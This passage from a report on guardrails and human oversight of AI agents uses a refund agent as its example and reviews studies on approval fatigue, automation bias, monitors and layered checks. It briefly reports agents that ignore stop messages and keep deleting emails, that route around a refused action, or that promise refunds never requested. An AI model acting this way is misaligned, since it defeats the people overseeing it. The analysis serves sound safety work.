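|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | Amounts, ownership, approvals, order of tool calls | Also consent, explanations and requests in free text |
| Guarantee | No forbidden call runs, if the rule and records are right and every call passes through the check | Violations become less likely |
| Running cost | Usually a database lookup | A model call for each check |
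| Setting up | Developers write and test each rule | Staff supply the policy, then review any checklist or map |
| Typical false block | A rule that is stricter than the policy | A literal reading of the policy or the customer |

PolicyGuard added only one to two cents per conversation with the GPT and Claude models and less than one cent with Gemini. PolicyGuide costs about 40 cents per conversation because it runs far more often, which is a lot for a shop whose average refund is $20. PolicyGuard's delay may matter more than its cost. It added 13 seconds per task with GPT-5.4, 19 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Replacing the GPT-5.4 verifier with a smaller model removed nearly all the delay but lowered pass^4 from 58% to 52%.

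Checks written in code can produce more false blocks than other methods. Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that converts a policy into Python checks. The checks had no access to the conversation, and they blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. ToolGuard lowered pass^4 by 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it by 6 points for GPT-5.4. The Carnegie Mellon checks didn't reduce task success on a corrected version of the same airline test. The two experiments used different models, so they don't isolate the reason, but ToolGuard's fixed error messages often led agents to retry blindly, while the Carnegie Mellon checks returned messages identifying the requirement the call had broken.

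A weak verifier can be much worse than either. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter judge model, on the shop tasks. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent obeyed the rules and completed the task in 26% of runs with no guardrail, but in only 10% with DynaGuard. With DynaGuard, the agent still opened customers' orders without checking who was asking. A shop that buys a verifier should therefore test it on requests that deserve a refund as well as those that don't.

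The methods work well together if the shop uses each for the rules it suits. Code should check the amount, the owner of the order, earlier refunds and the approval, since a mistake there costs money and the facts are in the database. A verifier can then check the rules that depend on what the customer and the agent wrote. Running the code first avoids paying for a model call on a refund that can't go ahead. The verifier should be able to block a refund the code allows but not allow one the code has refused, because otherwise a customer could get around the approval rule by persuading the verifier. Neither check catches the agent promising a refund it never requests, so the shop has to inspect the agent's messages separately or build refund confirmations from the payment record.

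## Human oversight: how it works and how well

When the refund tool rejects the agent's request for an $80 refund, the case goes to a staff member. The $50 rule protects the shop only if that person examines the case and is free to refuse the refund. Forms of human oversight differ in what the person sees and how long they have to react.

### Five forms of oversight

| Form | What the person sees | Time available | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
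|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The steps the agent intends to take | Usually plenty, since nothing has started | A misunderstood goal, a missing step | Mistakes that depend on facts the agent finds later |
| Approving an action | One tool call, such as an $80 refund | Seconds or minutes, while the customer waits | A wrong amount or recipient | Harm that builds up over several calls |
| Monitoring | Messages and tool calls as they happen | The gap between two calls | A loop, or work on the wrong order | A single fast action |
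| Handling escalated cases | The conversation and the reason for the transfer | Minutes or hours | Mistakes in the cases that arrive | Cases the agent wrongly settles itself |
| Auditing | Records of finished cases | Hours or days | Patterns, such as repeated refunds to one customer | Anything missing from the sample or the log |

A plan might read "look up the order, check the policy, refund $80". A reviewer could notice that it has no approval step but couldn't know that the order already had a $40 refund, because the agent hasn't looked up the order yet.

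When a person approves single actions, the quality of oversight depends heavily on what the approval screen shows. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four designs. Applied to refunds, the simplest would show only a request to use the refund tool. The second would add the order number and the amount, $80. The third would also show the $50 rule and a chronological log of earlier calls. The fourth would contain the same facts as the third but link calls that contribute to one outcome, so two $40 refunds on the same order would appear as a total of $80.

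The reviewer may also be able to do more than approve or reject an action. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors, describes several commercial systems (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject a tool call. For example, a staff member who learns that the customer is keeping the headphones' $10 case could change the refund to $70.

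Monitoring works only if the person can stop the agent in time. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, has a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise it on sensitive sites such as email. A refund call can finish in under a second, so a person watching the shop's agent would need software that delays the payment. The stop control also has to work when the agent ignores messages, as OpenClaw did when it kept deleting its owner's emails. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build the control outside the agent's reasoning loop and to include milder options, such as slowing or pausing the agent.

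Escalation brings a case to a person only when something triggers it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which an automated check reviews the coding agent's actions and can block them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. This trigger doesn't require the agent to recognise that it is in trouble. But an agent that wrongly refuses a customer a $30 refund triggers no escalation, so staff who handle only escalated cases never hear from that customer. Zhu and Cai point out that people affected by an agent may have no part in operating it, and so need their own way to contest what it does. A shop could give customers a button for reaching a person.

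Auditors have time, but small random samples miss rare errors. If 1% of refunds are wrong and an auditor reads 100 at random, the chance of finding none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the auditor has to read about 300. The auditor will often catch more errors by also checking suspicious groups, such as orders with several refunds.

### Conditions for effective oversight

To judge the $80 refund, a member of staff needs the order record, the conversation, knowledge of the policy, and enough time to use them. They also need the authority to refuse, and the shop must still be able to stop or recover the payment. If any of these is missing, they can still press "approve", and the shop's records will look the same. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating the existence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

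Approval requests often lack the information a person needs to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

Authority to refuse depends partly on how the shop judges its staff. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that the person overseeing an agent shouldn't benefit from approving its output, and that companies drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A shop that counts closed cases per hour gives staff a reason to approve refunds, because approving takes one click and refusing means writing to an annoyed customer.

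The refusal also has to bind the agent, because agents typically look for another route after a denial. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent continue by other means, and could no longer tell whether it respected the limit they had tried to set. Similarly, a refund agent that is denied a refund might issue $80 in store credit instead.

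Holding approved refunds for an hour would give staff time to correct a mistake. Customers would notice the delay less than they would notice the shop trying to take the money back.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests.

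That approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them, and a reviewer who read nothing would approve 100%. A test of reviewers' attention has to include requests they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

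The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work, though knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers who got through 50 requests and those who didn't. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, only a very large bias could turn 13.6% into a reassuring figure.

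Many users skip permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions. Automatic approval was also a factor in 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files. Some users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

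Users have few good alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only other option was often a language model that reviews the actions and gives the user little or no control. People can write permission rules in advance, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that these may not fit a later situation.

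Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with a stream of small ones. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so this rate doesn't mean they are catching 13 times as many dangerous actions.

These results may not carry over to a shop. A programmer approves commands while trying to finish something else, whereas a refund reviewer's whole job may be to check refunds. The shop can measure its own reviewers' attention by planting known errors among the real requests, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. One could be a request for an $80 refund on an order that the shop has already refunded in full. If a reviewer misses planted errors, the shop could give them a break or a different task. The method is also workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to spot the planted errors without getting better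 at catching real ones.

An attacker can tire reviewers on purpose. Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a dishonest customer could send a dozen valid requests just above $50 before a false one.

### Over-reliance on the agent's advice

A reviewer who reads every request can still approve the agent's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes this worse when the reviewer sees the suggestion before forming an opinion. If the approval screen begins "Customer eligible, recommend refund of $80", the reviewer may read the order record looking for confirmation.

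In the studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A refund request that cites version 7 of the policy could reassure a reviewer in the same way, even if they never open the policy.

One remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's recommendation. The software shows the order record and the customer's request, and reveals the recommendation after the reviewer records a decision. The shop also gets a record of how often the reviewer and the agent disagree. Reviewing this way takes longer, and early evidence suggests that people like systems less when the design reduces over-reliance.

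### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. She called this an irony of automation. If an AI agent handled a shop's routine refunds, staff who once decided every refund might see only the disputed ones. New employees would start with the hardest cases without having practised on easier ones.

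Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on their overseers. They cite studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and loss of skill. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence. Measuring brain connectivity during essay writing does not directly test whether someone can still judge a refund.

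Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI for their own tasks, not people who supervise agents for months. Skill loss is a plausible risk, but its size is much less certain than that of approval fatigue. A shop can guard against skill loss by having staff decide some ordinary refunds without the agent. Comparing their decisions with the agent's would also reveal some of the agent's mistakes.

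### Too many agents per person

One person often supervises several agents. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. This is a customer story from a vendor, so it shows only that some people work this way.

A simple calculation shows how the number of agents affects the reviewer. Suppose each refund agent passes on six cases an hour and each case takes two minutes to review. One agent then takes up 12 minutes of the reviewer's hour, and five agents fill it completely. If cases arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review begins:

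wait = review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. With two agents, u is 0.4 and the average customer waits 1.3 minutes. With four agents, u is 0.8 and the wait is 8 minutes. With five, the queue keeps growing.

The reviewer can shorten the queue by reading less. With four agents, cutting each review from two minutes to one reduces the wait from 8 minutes to 40 seconds. A team that measures only waiting times would see this as an improvement. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review times alongside approval rates, since faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate can mean that the reviewer is paying less attention.

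### Directing reviewers to the right decisions

If people can't check everything, software could point them to the decisions that most need checking. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests how well language models do this for coding agents. It has three parts with 100 examples each. In the first, the model looks for program behaviour that the incomplete instructions never mentioned. In the second, it looks for places where the program departs from its instructions but still passes the existing tests.

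The third part uses real conversations between people and coding agents, which makes it the most relevant to refunds. The researchers cut off each conversation just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The model had to identify the decision that most needed the user's attention and cite the evidence for it. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

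The researchers also tested a way of organising the evidence. Ordinary software, with no language model, groups each of the user's demands with the agent's actions and replies, and keeps links to the original record. The monitoring model reads this version instead of the raw record.

With the raw record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the conversations. Every model improved with the organised version, and the range rose to 37% to 61%. For three of the models, the average with the raw record fell from 67% in the shortest third of conversations to 42% in the longest third.

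Every conversation in that test contained a decision worth checking, which isn't true of an agent's ordinary work. Sun and colleagues therefore gave three models 50 conversations that warranted an alert and 50 that didn't. The table applies the resulting rates to 1,000 conversations, assuming 50 of them contain a decision worth checking.

| Model and input | Correct alerts (out of 50) | False alarms (out of 950) | Share of alerts that are correct |
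|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw record | 45 | 836 | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, organised | 47 | 798 | 6% |
| Kimi K3, raw record | 25 | 380 | 6% |
| Kimi K3, organised | 29 | 285 | 9% |
| GLM-5.3, raw record | 23 | 342 | 6% |
| GLM-5.3, organised | 27 | 152 | 15% |

If conversations were flagged at random, 5% of the alerts would be correct, so GPT-5.6 Luna saves a reviewer almost no work. GLM-5.3 with organised evidence is more useful, since a reviewer would read 179 conversations instead of 1,000 and find 27 of the 50 problems. They would miss the other 23, and 85% of what they read would be false alarms, which could cause fatigue. The exact numbers are uncertain because each rate comes from only 50 conversations.

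Sun and colleagues also connected the method to Codex for five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, the plan didn't state whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Codex asked the user when the review was in place, but chose accuracy on its own without it. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the review and in none without it, but the researchers ran each version only once and had picked tasks that contained such problems.

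These experiments scored the models' alerts, not the decisions human reviewers made after reading them. A refund conversation is also usually much shorter than a coding session, so the important decision should be easier to find. A useful alert might read "The agent did not ask for a photo before accepting that the headphones arrived broken".

### Objections to the case against current oversight

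Mitchell and colleagues conclude in a position paper that current agents weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. They also respond to three opposing views.

One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper's reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and expects the person to authorise them, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The usage data partly support the objection. According to Bengio and colleagues, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, so they may be replacing approval with monitoring. That adaptation is sensible for reversible work but helps less with payments, which may be complete before anyone interrupts.

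Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problems of oversight, and several of their proposals are tools. But explanations can be wrong, and people rarely study them in detail. A better interface also can't give a tired reviewer a break or teach them the refund policy. In AgentMonBench, organising the evidence helped, but many problems still went unflagged.

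The third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as agents become better aligned, meaning they more reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues object that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that an agent's users can want conflicting things, as the customer and the shop do over the $80.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop as a risk, but don't measure it. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that discourage checking, which would make later reviews worse. The mechanism is credible because models do learn to produce what their raters approve. A developer could reduce the risk by leaving approvals from reviewers who miss planted errors out of the training data.

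### Article 14 and the Singapore Consensus

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, watch for anomalies and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

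These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decides whether a customer qualifies for a loan could be.

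Article 14 covers most of the conditions for effective oversight, though it is easier to verify that a system has a stop button than that its overseer is alert. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must do without addressing whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

In the Singapore Consensus, which is not a law, Bengio and colleagues write that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. They call for human decisions at set intervention points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's own framework for agents lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. The $50 rule is an intervention point based on the stakes. The shop could add one for closing an account, which may be hard to undo,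 and another for a customer's fifth refund in a month.

The Consensus also recommends relaxing approval requirements when an agent has proved reliable. A shop might raise its approval threshold for refunds from $50 to $100 after staff have approved 1,000 in a row. But staff who approve without reading would produce the same record, so the shop should first audit a sample of those refunds and check how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

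## Guardrails and human oversight compared

A shop can use written constraints, retrieval, code-enforced rules and human review on the same $80 refund, but it doesn't have the resources to apply all four thoroughly to every action. The table compares what each one adds.

| | Written constraint | Retrieval | Code-enforced rule | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Breaches of any rule the model can read, including rules about tone | Guesses where a record has the answer | Wrong amounts, missing approvals, steps out of order | Also problems that no rule describes |
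| Errors missed | Rules the model overlooks or misreads | Outdated records, and good records wrongly applied | Anything outside the rule or the database | Errors that look normal, and cases nobody sends for review |
| Added time | Almost none | Usually seconds | Usually milliseconds | Half a minute to hours |
| Main cost | Writing and testing the prompt | Keeping records current | Developers' time, and good requests blocked | Wages for every case |
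| Consistency | Varies between runs | Varies with the query | Same input, same result | Varies with the reviewer and the workload |
| Resistance to manipulation | Weak | Weak, and planted text adds a risk | Strong, but only for what the rule checks | Depends on the evidence and the reviewer's attention |
| Who answers for a mistake | The company | The company | The company | The company |

Coded rules stop manipulation only when an attack has to break one of them. For example, a $50 refund limit does not stop a customer from getting a refund by falsely claiming that a $40 pair of headphones arrived broken. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for groups of cooperating agents, fixed checks on routing, format and capabilities lowered the attack success rate only from 27.1% to 26.4%, which is within the margin of error. Guardrails on the individual agents cut the success rate of one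 set of attacks from 44.6% to 15.0%.

A faster guard can also leave more ordinary tasks unfinished. *Jev-Guard* (2026) compared two guards, one that checks actions against an editable tree of policies and one that uses a language model as a judge. Neither guard let an attacker fully achieve a goal. The policy-tree guard took 1.33 seconds per ordinary task and the judge took 4.80, but the agent completed 51 of 64 ordinary tasks with the policy-tree guard and 57 with the judge.

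Human review has the broadest entry in the first row, but people often miss errors that give no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced such errors. Participants who missed them were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks or misread the evidence. Better interfaces may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

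The amount of human review an agent needs also depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A likely reason is that the first system's mistakes were harder to distinguish from its correct work. A shop choosing between two agents should therefore compare the staff time each needs as well as its accuracy.

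### An experiment with human gates and fixed code

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested HLER, a system in which AI agents carry out social science research. The agents propose a question, choose a method, analyse a dataset and draft a paper. The researchers ran HLER 100 times with constraints and 100 times without, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four datasets in both arms.

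In the constrained arm, a person had to approve the research question, the identification strategy (the argument for treating a correlation as cause and effect) and the decision to publish. Fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results. In the unconstrained arm, the model wrote its own code and moved from stage to stage without approval. Three experts, who didn't know which arm a run came from, found critical failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones.

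The drop is large, but the arms differed in both the human gates and the code, so it can't be attributed to the gates alone. The scoring also favoured the gates, because a run counted as a success at containing failure when a person refused to approve a flawed study. In the constrained arm, 35% of runs lacked a credible identification strategy, so at least 19 of the 100 runs had a serious weakness without counting as failures. If every run with weak identification counted as a failure, the constrained arm's failure rate would be at least 35%, about half the unconstrained rate instead of less than a quarter.

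Stopping bad studies is useful, just as stopping bad refunds is useful to a shop. But a rule that scores reviewers only on the bad studies they stop would give a perfect score to a reviewer who rejected everything.

Zhu and colleagues varied the gates and the code separately in another 80 runs on two of the datasets. The table shows the failure rates, each from 20 runs.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
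|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

On average, fixed code lowered the failure rate by 30 points and human gates lowered it by 20. This suggests both help, but the groups are very small. With fixed code already in place, adding the gates cut failures from seven to four, which could easily be chance. Removing both protections raised the failure rate by 50 points, more than the 40-point sum of the effects of removing each one alone, but the researchers treat this apparent interaction as exploratory.

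One run shows how code and a person can work together. The system proposed measuring how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents. Fixed code found that the two groups had not followed similar trends before the scheme began. The model's early drafts understated the problem, but the person at the final gate refused to approve the study. Software could help a refund reviewer in the same way by calculating the total already refunded on an order, which the agent's summary might leave out.

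This small experiment is the closest available test of the two kinds of protection. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) also removed an approval step, from software that governs robots. The software blocked every unapproved high-risk request with the step in place and none without it, but a random process supplied the approvals, so the result doesn't measure human judgement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how AI developers review their own agents' work, reports no public test of how well people catch what automated monitors miss. No published experiment seems to have varied human review and guardrails separately for an agent that issues refunds or changes accounts.

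### A day of 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions in a day and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewing every action at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they miss 40.

Now suppose code blocks 70 of the errors. Software then flags 500 actions for review, which contain 20 of the remaining 30 errors. Reviewers catch 60% of those 20, or 12. Eight flagged errors and ten unflagged ones pass, making 18 in total, and the review takes just over four hours. The calculation is

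errors that pass = E × (1 − b) × (1 − f × c),

where E is the number of errors, b is the share that code blocks, f is the share of the rest that software flags, and c is the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch. Here it gives 100 × 0.3 × (1 − 2/3 × 0.6) = 18.

| Change to the example | Errors that pass | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 4.2 |
| Reviewers catch 90% | 12 | 4.2 |
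| Reviewers catch 13.6% | 27 | 4.2 |
| Staff review 500 actions chosen at random | 29 | 4.2 |
| Software flags 1,000 actions, containing 25 of the 30 errors | 15 | 8.3 |
| Code blocks 90 errors, and software flags two-thirds of the rest | 6 | 4.2 |
| Code blocks 40 errors, and software flags two-thirds of the rest | 36 | 4.2 |

In Anthropic's study of approval fatigue, 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. Increasing the number of errors the code blocks from 70 to 90 helps more than raising the reviewers' catch rate from 60% to 90%. Even perfect reviewers would miss ten errors, because they see only the flagged actions.

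The example also assumes an unusually good alarm. About 4% of the flagged actions are wrong, 13 times the share among all actions that get past the code. For the best alarm in AgentMonBench, the test of monitoring models for coding agents, the share among flagged actions was only three times the overall share. At that alarm's rates, the software would flag about 1,600 actions, including 16 of the 30 errors. The review would take 13 hours, three times as long as in the original example, and 20 errors would pass, slightly more than before.

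The count leaves out correct actions that the code blocks by mistake. If the code blocked 1% of the 9,900 correct actions, it would refuse 99 valid requests, more than the 70 errors it prevented. The count also gives every error equal weight, although the company would care much more about one deleted account than about several mistaken $10 refunds.

### When layers miss the same errors

The result of 18 depends on reviewers catching 60% of the errors that the code missed. A company is more likely to know the share they catch across all errors, which can be misleading. Suppose reviewers would catch 60 of the day's 100 errors if they saw every action. These could include 54 of the 70 that the code also blocks, such as refunds over the limit, but only 6 of the 30 that it misses. Reviewers would then catch 20% of the errors that reach them, and 26 would pass instead of 18.

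With the same overall catch rate of 60%, as few as 10 errors would pass if reviewers caught every error that code misses, and as many as 30 would pass if they caught none.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often two automated checks miss the same action, using 560 agent actions that a guardrail should block. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 7 actions (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 29 misses in common (5.2%), compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

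Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

n = ln(P) / ln(g),

where P is the share of errors that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Adding the second judge was therefore worth only about a third of an independent layer. The rules and the judge together come to about 2.1.

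A layer can miss too much to be a good backup, even if its errors differ from another layer's. The rules missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud systems, which they weren't written for, so they could stop only about half of what a judge let through. Yang also found that improving a layer may add no protection to the combined system. Extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but stopped none of the actions that a group of three judges had missed. The tests didn't include an attacker looking for actions that would get past every layer.

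One of the judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The measured quality of an automated check can therefore depend heavily on human reviewers, whom Yang didn't test.

People's errors also overlap with a model's, though apparently less than two models' errors do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had 416 people judge 3,957 items, including agents' plans, factual questions and possible deception. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of items, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The researchers chose tasks that were difficult for both people and models, so these rates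 don't apply to routine refunds.

People still had something to add, since they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. However, showing them the model's suggestions seemed to remove much of this advantage. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people answered 36.7% correctly without help but only 20.6% with three suggested answers, although their overall accuracy barely changed. Over-reliance on the suggestions is a plausible explanation, but the researchers don't claim that the suggestions caused the whole drop.

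Some cases are hard for both people and AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a study of breast cancer screening in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people's and models' forecasting errors were positively correlated, and that prompting a model to think differently reversed the correlation in only 1 of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

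A company should therefore test its reviewers on errors that its code doesn't catch. For example, it could plant a $30 refund for damage where the customer's photo shows a different product. A $500 refund with no approval is a poor test if the refund tool would reject it anyway.

### When an agent should ask

Only some refunds need a person's review. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model the choice of when to involve a person as a two-player game. At each step, the agent either takes its proposed action ("play") or asks first. At the same time, the person decides whether to trust the agent or check the action ("oversee"). The person can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the person checks; otherwise, the action goes ahead.

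In the simplest version, both players receive the same reward:

reward = −λ × (action is unsafe) − c₁ × (agent asks) − c₂ × (person checks).

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. λ is the cost of an unsafe action, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of asking and checking. For a single decision, suppose the chance that the action is unsafe is p and that checking always prevents the harm. Acting alone has an expected cost of pλ, while asking and checking costs c₁ + c₂. The agent should ask when

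p > (c₁ + c₂) / λ.

If a mistaken refund costs the shop $80, and asking a human reviewer and having them check cost $1 each, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 2.5%. For a $20 refund, the threshold is 10%. If reviewers catch only 60% of mistakes, asking prevents less harm, so the threshold for the $80 refund rises to about 4.2%.

Because the agent and the person choose at the same time, they can get stuck in a bad pattern. Suppose the agent always acts and the person always trusts it. If only the agent changes and starts asking, the action still goes ahead and the question is wasted effort. If only the person changes and starts checking, the check has no effect because the agent didn't ask. Neither gains by changing alone, even if every refund is wrong. The shop can break this pattern with code that holds every refund above $50 for approval, since the agent can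 then no longer choose whether to ask.

Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if an agent benefits from acting alone where it used to ask, the change can't leave the person worse off. One condition is that the game has a "potential", a single function that rises and falls with each player's gains from changing their own behaviour. Another is that questions are a burden, so the person gains nothing from an extra question beyond its effect on what happens. Both conditions hold when the agent and the person share a reward, but both may fail when, for example, an agent is rewarded for closing cases quickly and the shop it works for wants fewer wrong refunds.

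They also prove that the players can avoid all unsafe actions while asking and checking as little as possible, if a completely safe way of playing exists. That condition generally doesn't hold when reviewers miss 40% of mistakes. By design, the model also doesn't let the person override an agent that chooses to act, so it suits cooperative agents better than hostile ones.

The researchers tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. Another language model played the person and learned to check at almost exactly the same moments. The results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but not how a tired employee would respond to the questions.

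A real agent also has to estimate p, and its own confidence is a weak guide. In Shi and colleagues' study of human and AI judgements, if you picked one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one would have the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Help Net Security reports advice from security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute to send high-impact actions to a person whatever the agent's confidence, and to let low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high.

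### How much to rely on people

The same specialists argue that guardrails should be the main protection because they work even when the model misbehaves. "The model is never the control", they write. Their most important recommendation is default-deny, which means that software rejects every tool call that no rule permits. They also recommend automatic circuit breakers that suspend an agent when it crosses a set limit, without waiting for a person to confirm.

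Default-deny partly answers the objection that nobody can write a rule for every mistake. If the agent tries to delete an account, the call fails even if nobody anticipated it. But the agent can still misuse a call that the rules permit, such as by issuing a $30 refund for an item that isn't damaged. In the Carnegie Mellon study, code could enforce about three-quarters of the requirements, but the rest included rules that depend on common sense.

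Mitchell and colleagues argue for human oversight because of this gap. Companies build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, so testers can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance. They add that thorough testing of long tasks costs more than most companies can afford, and conclude that someone has to judge the agent's actions while it works. The HLER results weakly support this, since the difference between the two arms was largest on the least familiar dataset, a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. But that comparison again combines human gates with fixed code.

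This argument is weakest where it moves from unforeseen errors to the need for human reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers the objection that such arguments show only a need for independent checks, which a different kind of software might provide. It replies that people and models should share fewer mistakes than models share with each other, but that a company has to measure this and can easily lose the advantage by organising the review badly. The evidence on shared errors supports both parts of this reply.

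The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether reviewers catch errors that no rule anticipated, and there is little direct evidence on this question. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Even so, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 86 deployed systems found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

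For a refund agent, the case for relying mainly on guardrails is stronger, because the expensive mistakes are mostly predictable, code can cap the loss from each one, and staff can concentrate on the few unusual cases. That case is weaker for an agent with broad access to a company's systems, because rules cover less of what it might do and some of its mistakes may be permanent. People should approve more of this agent's actions, but the company shouldn't assume that they will catch most of the errors. Giving the agent less access may be safer.

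### Who answers for a mistake

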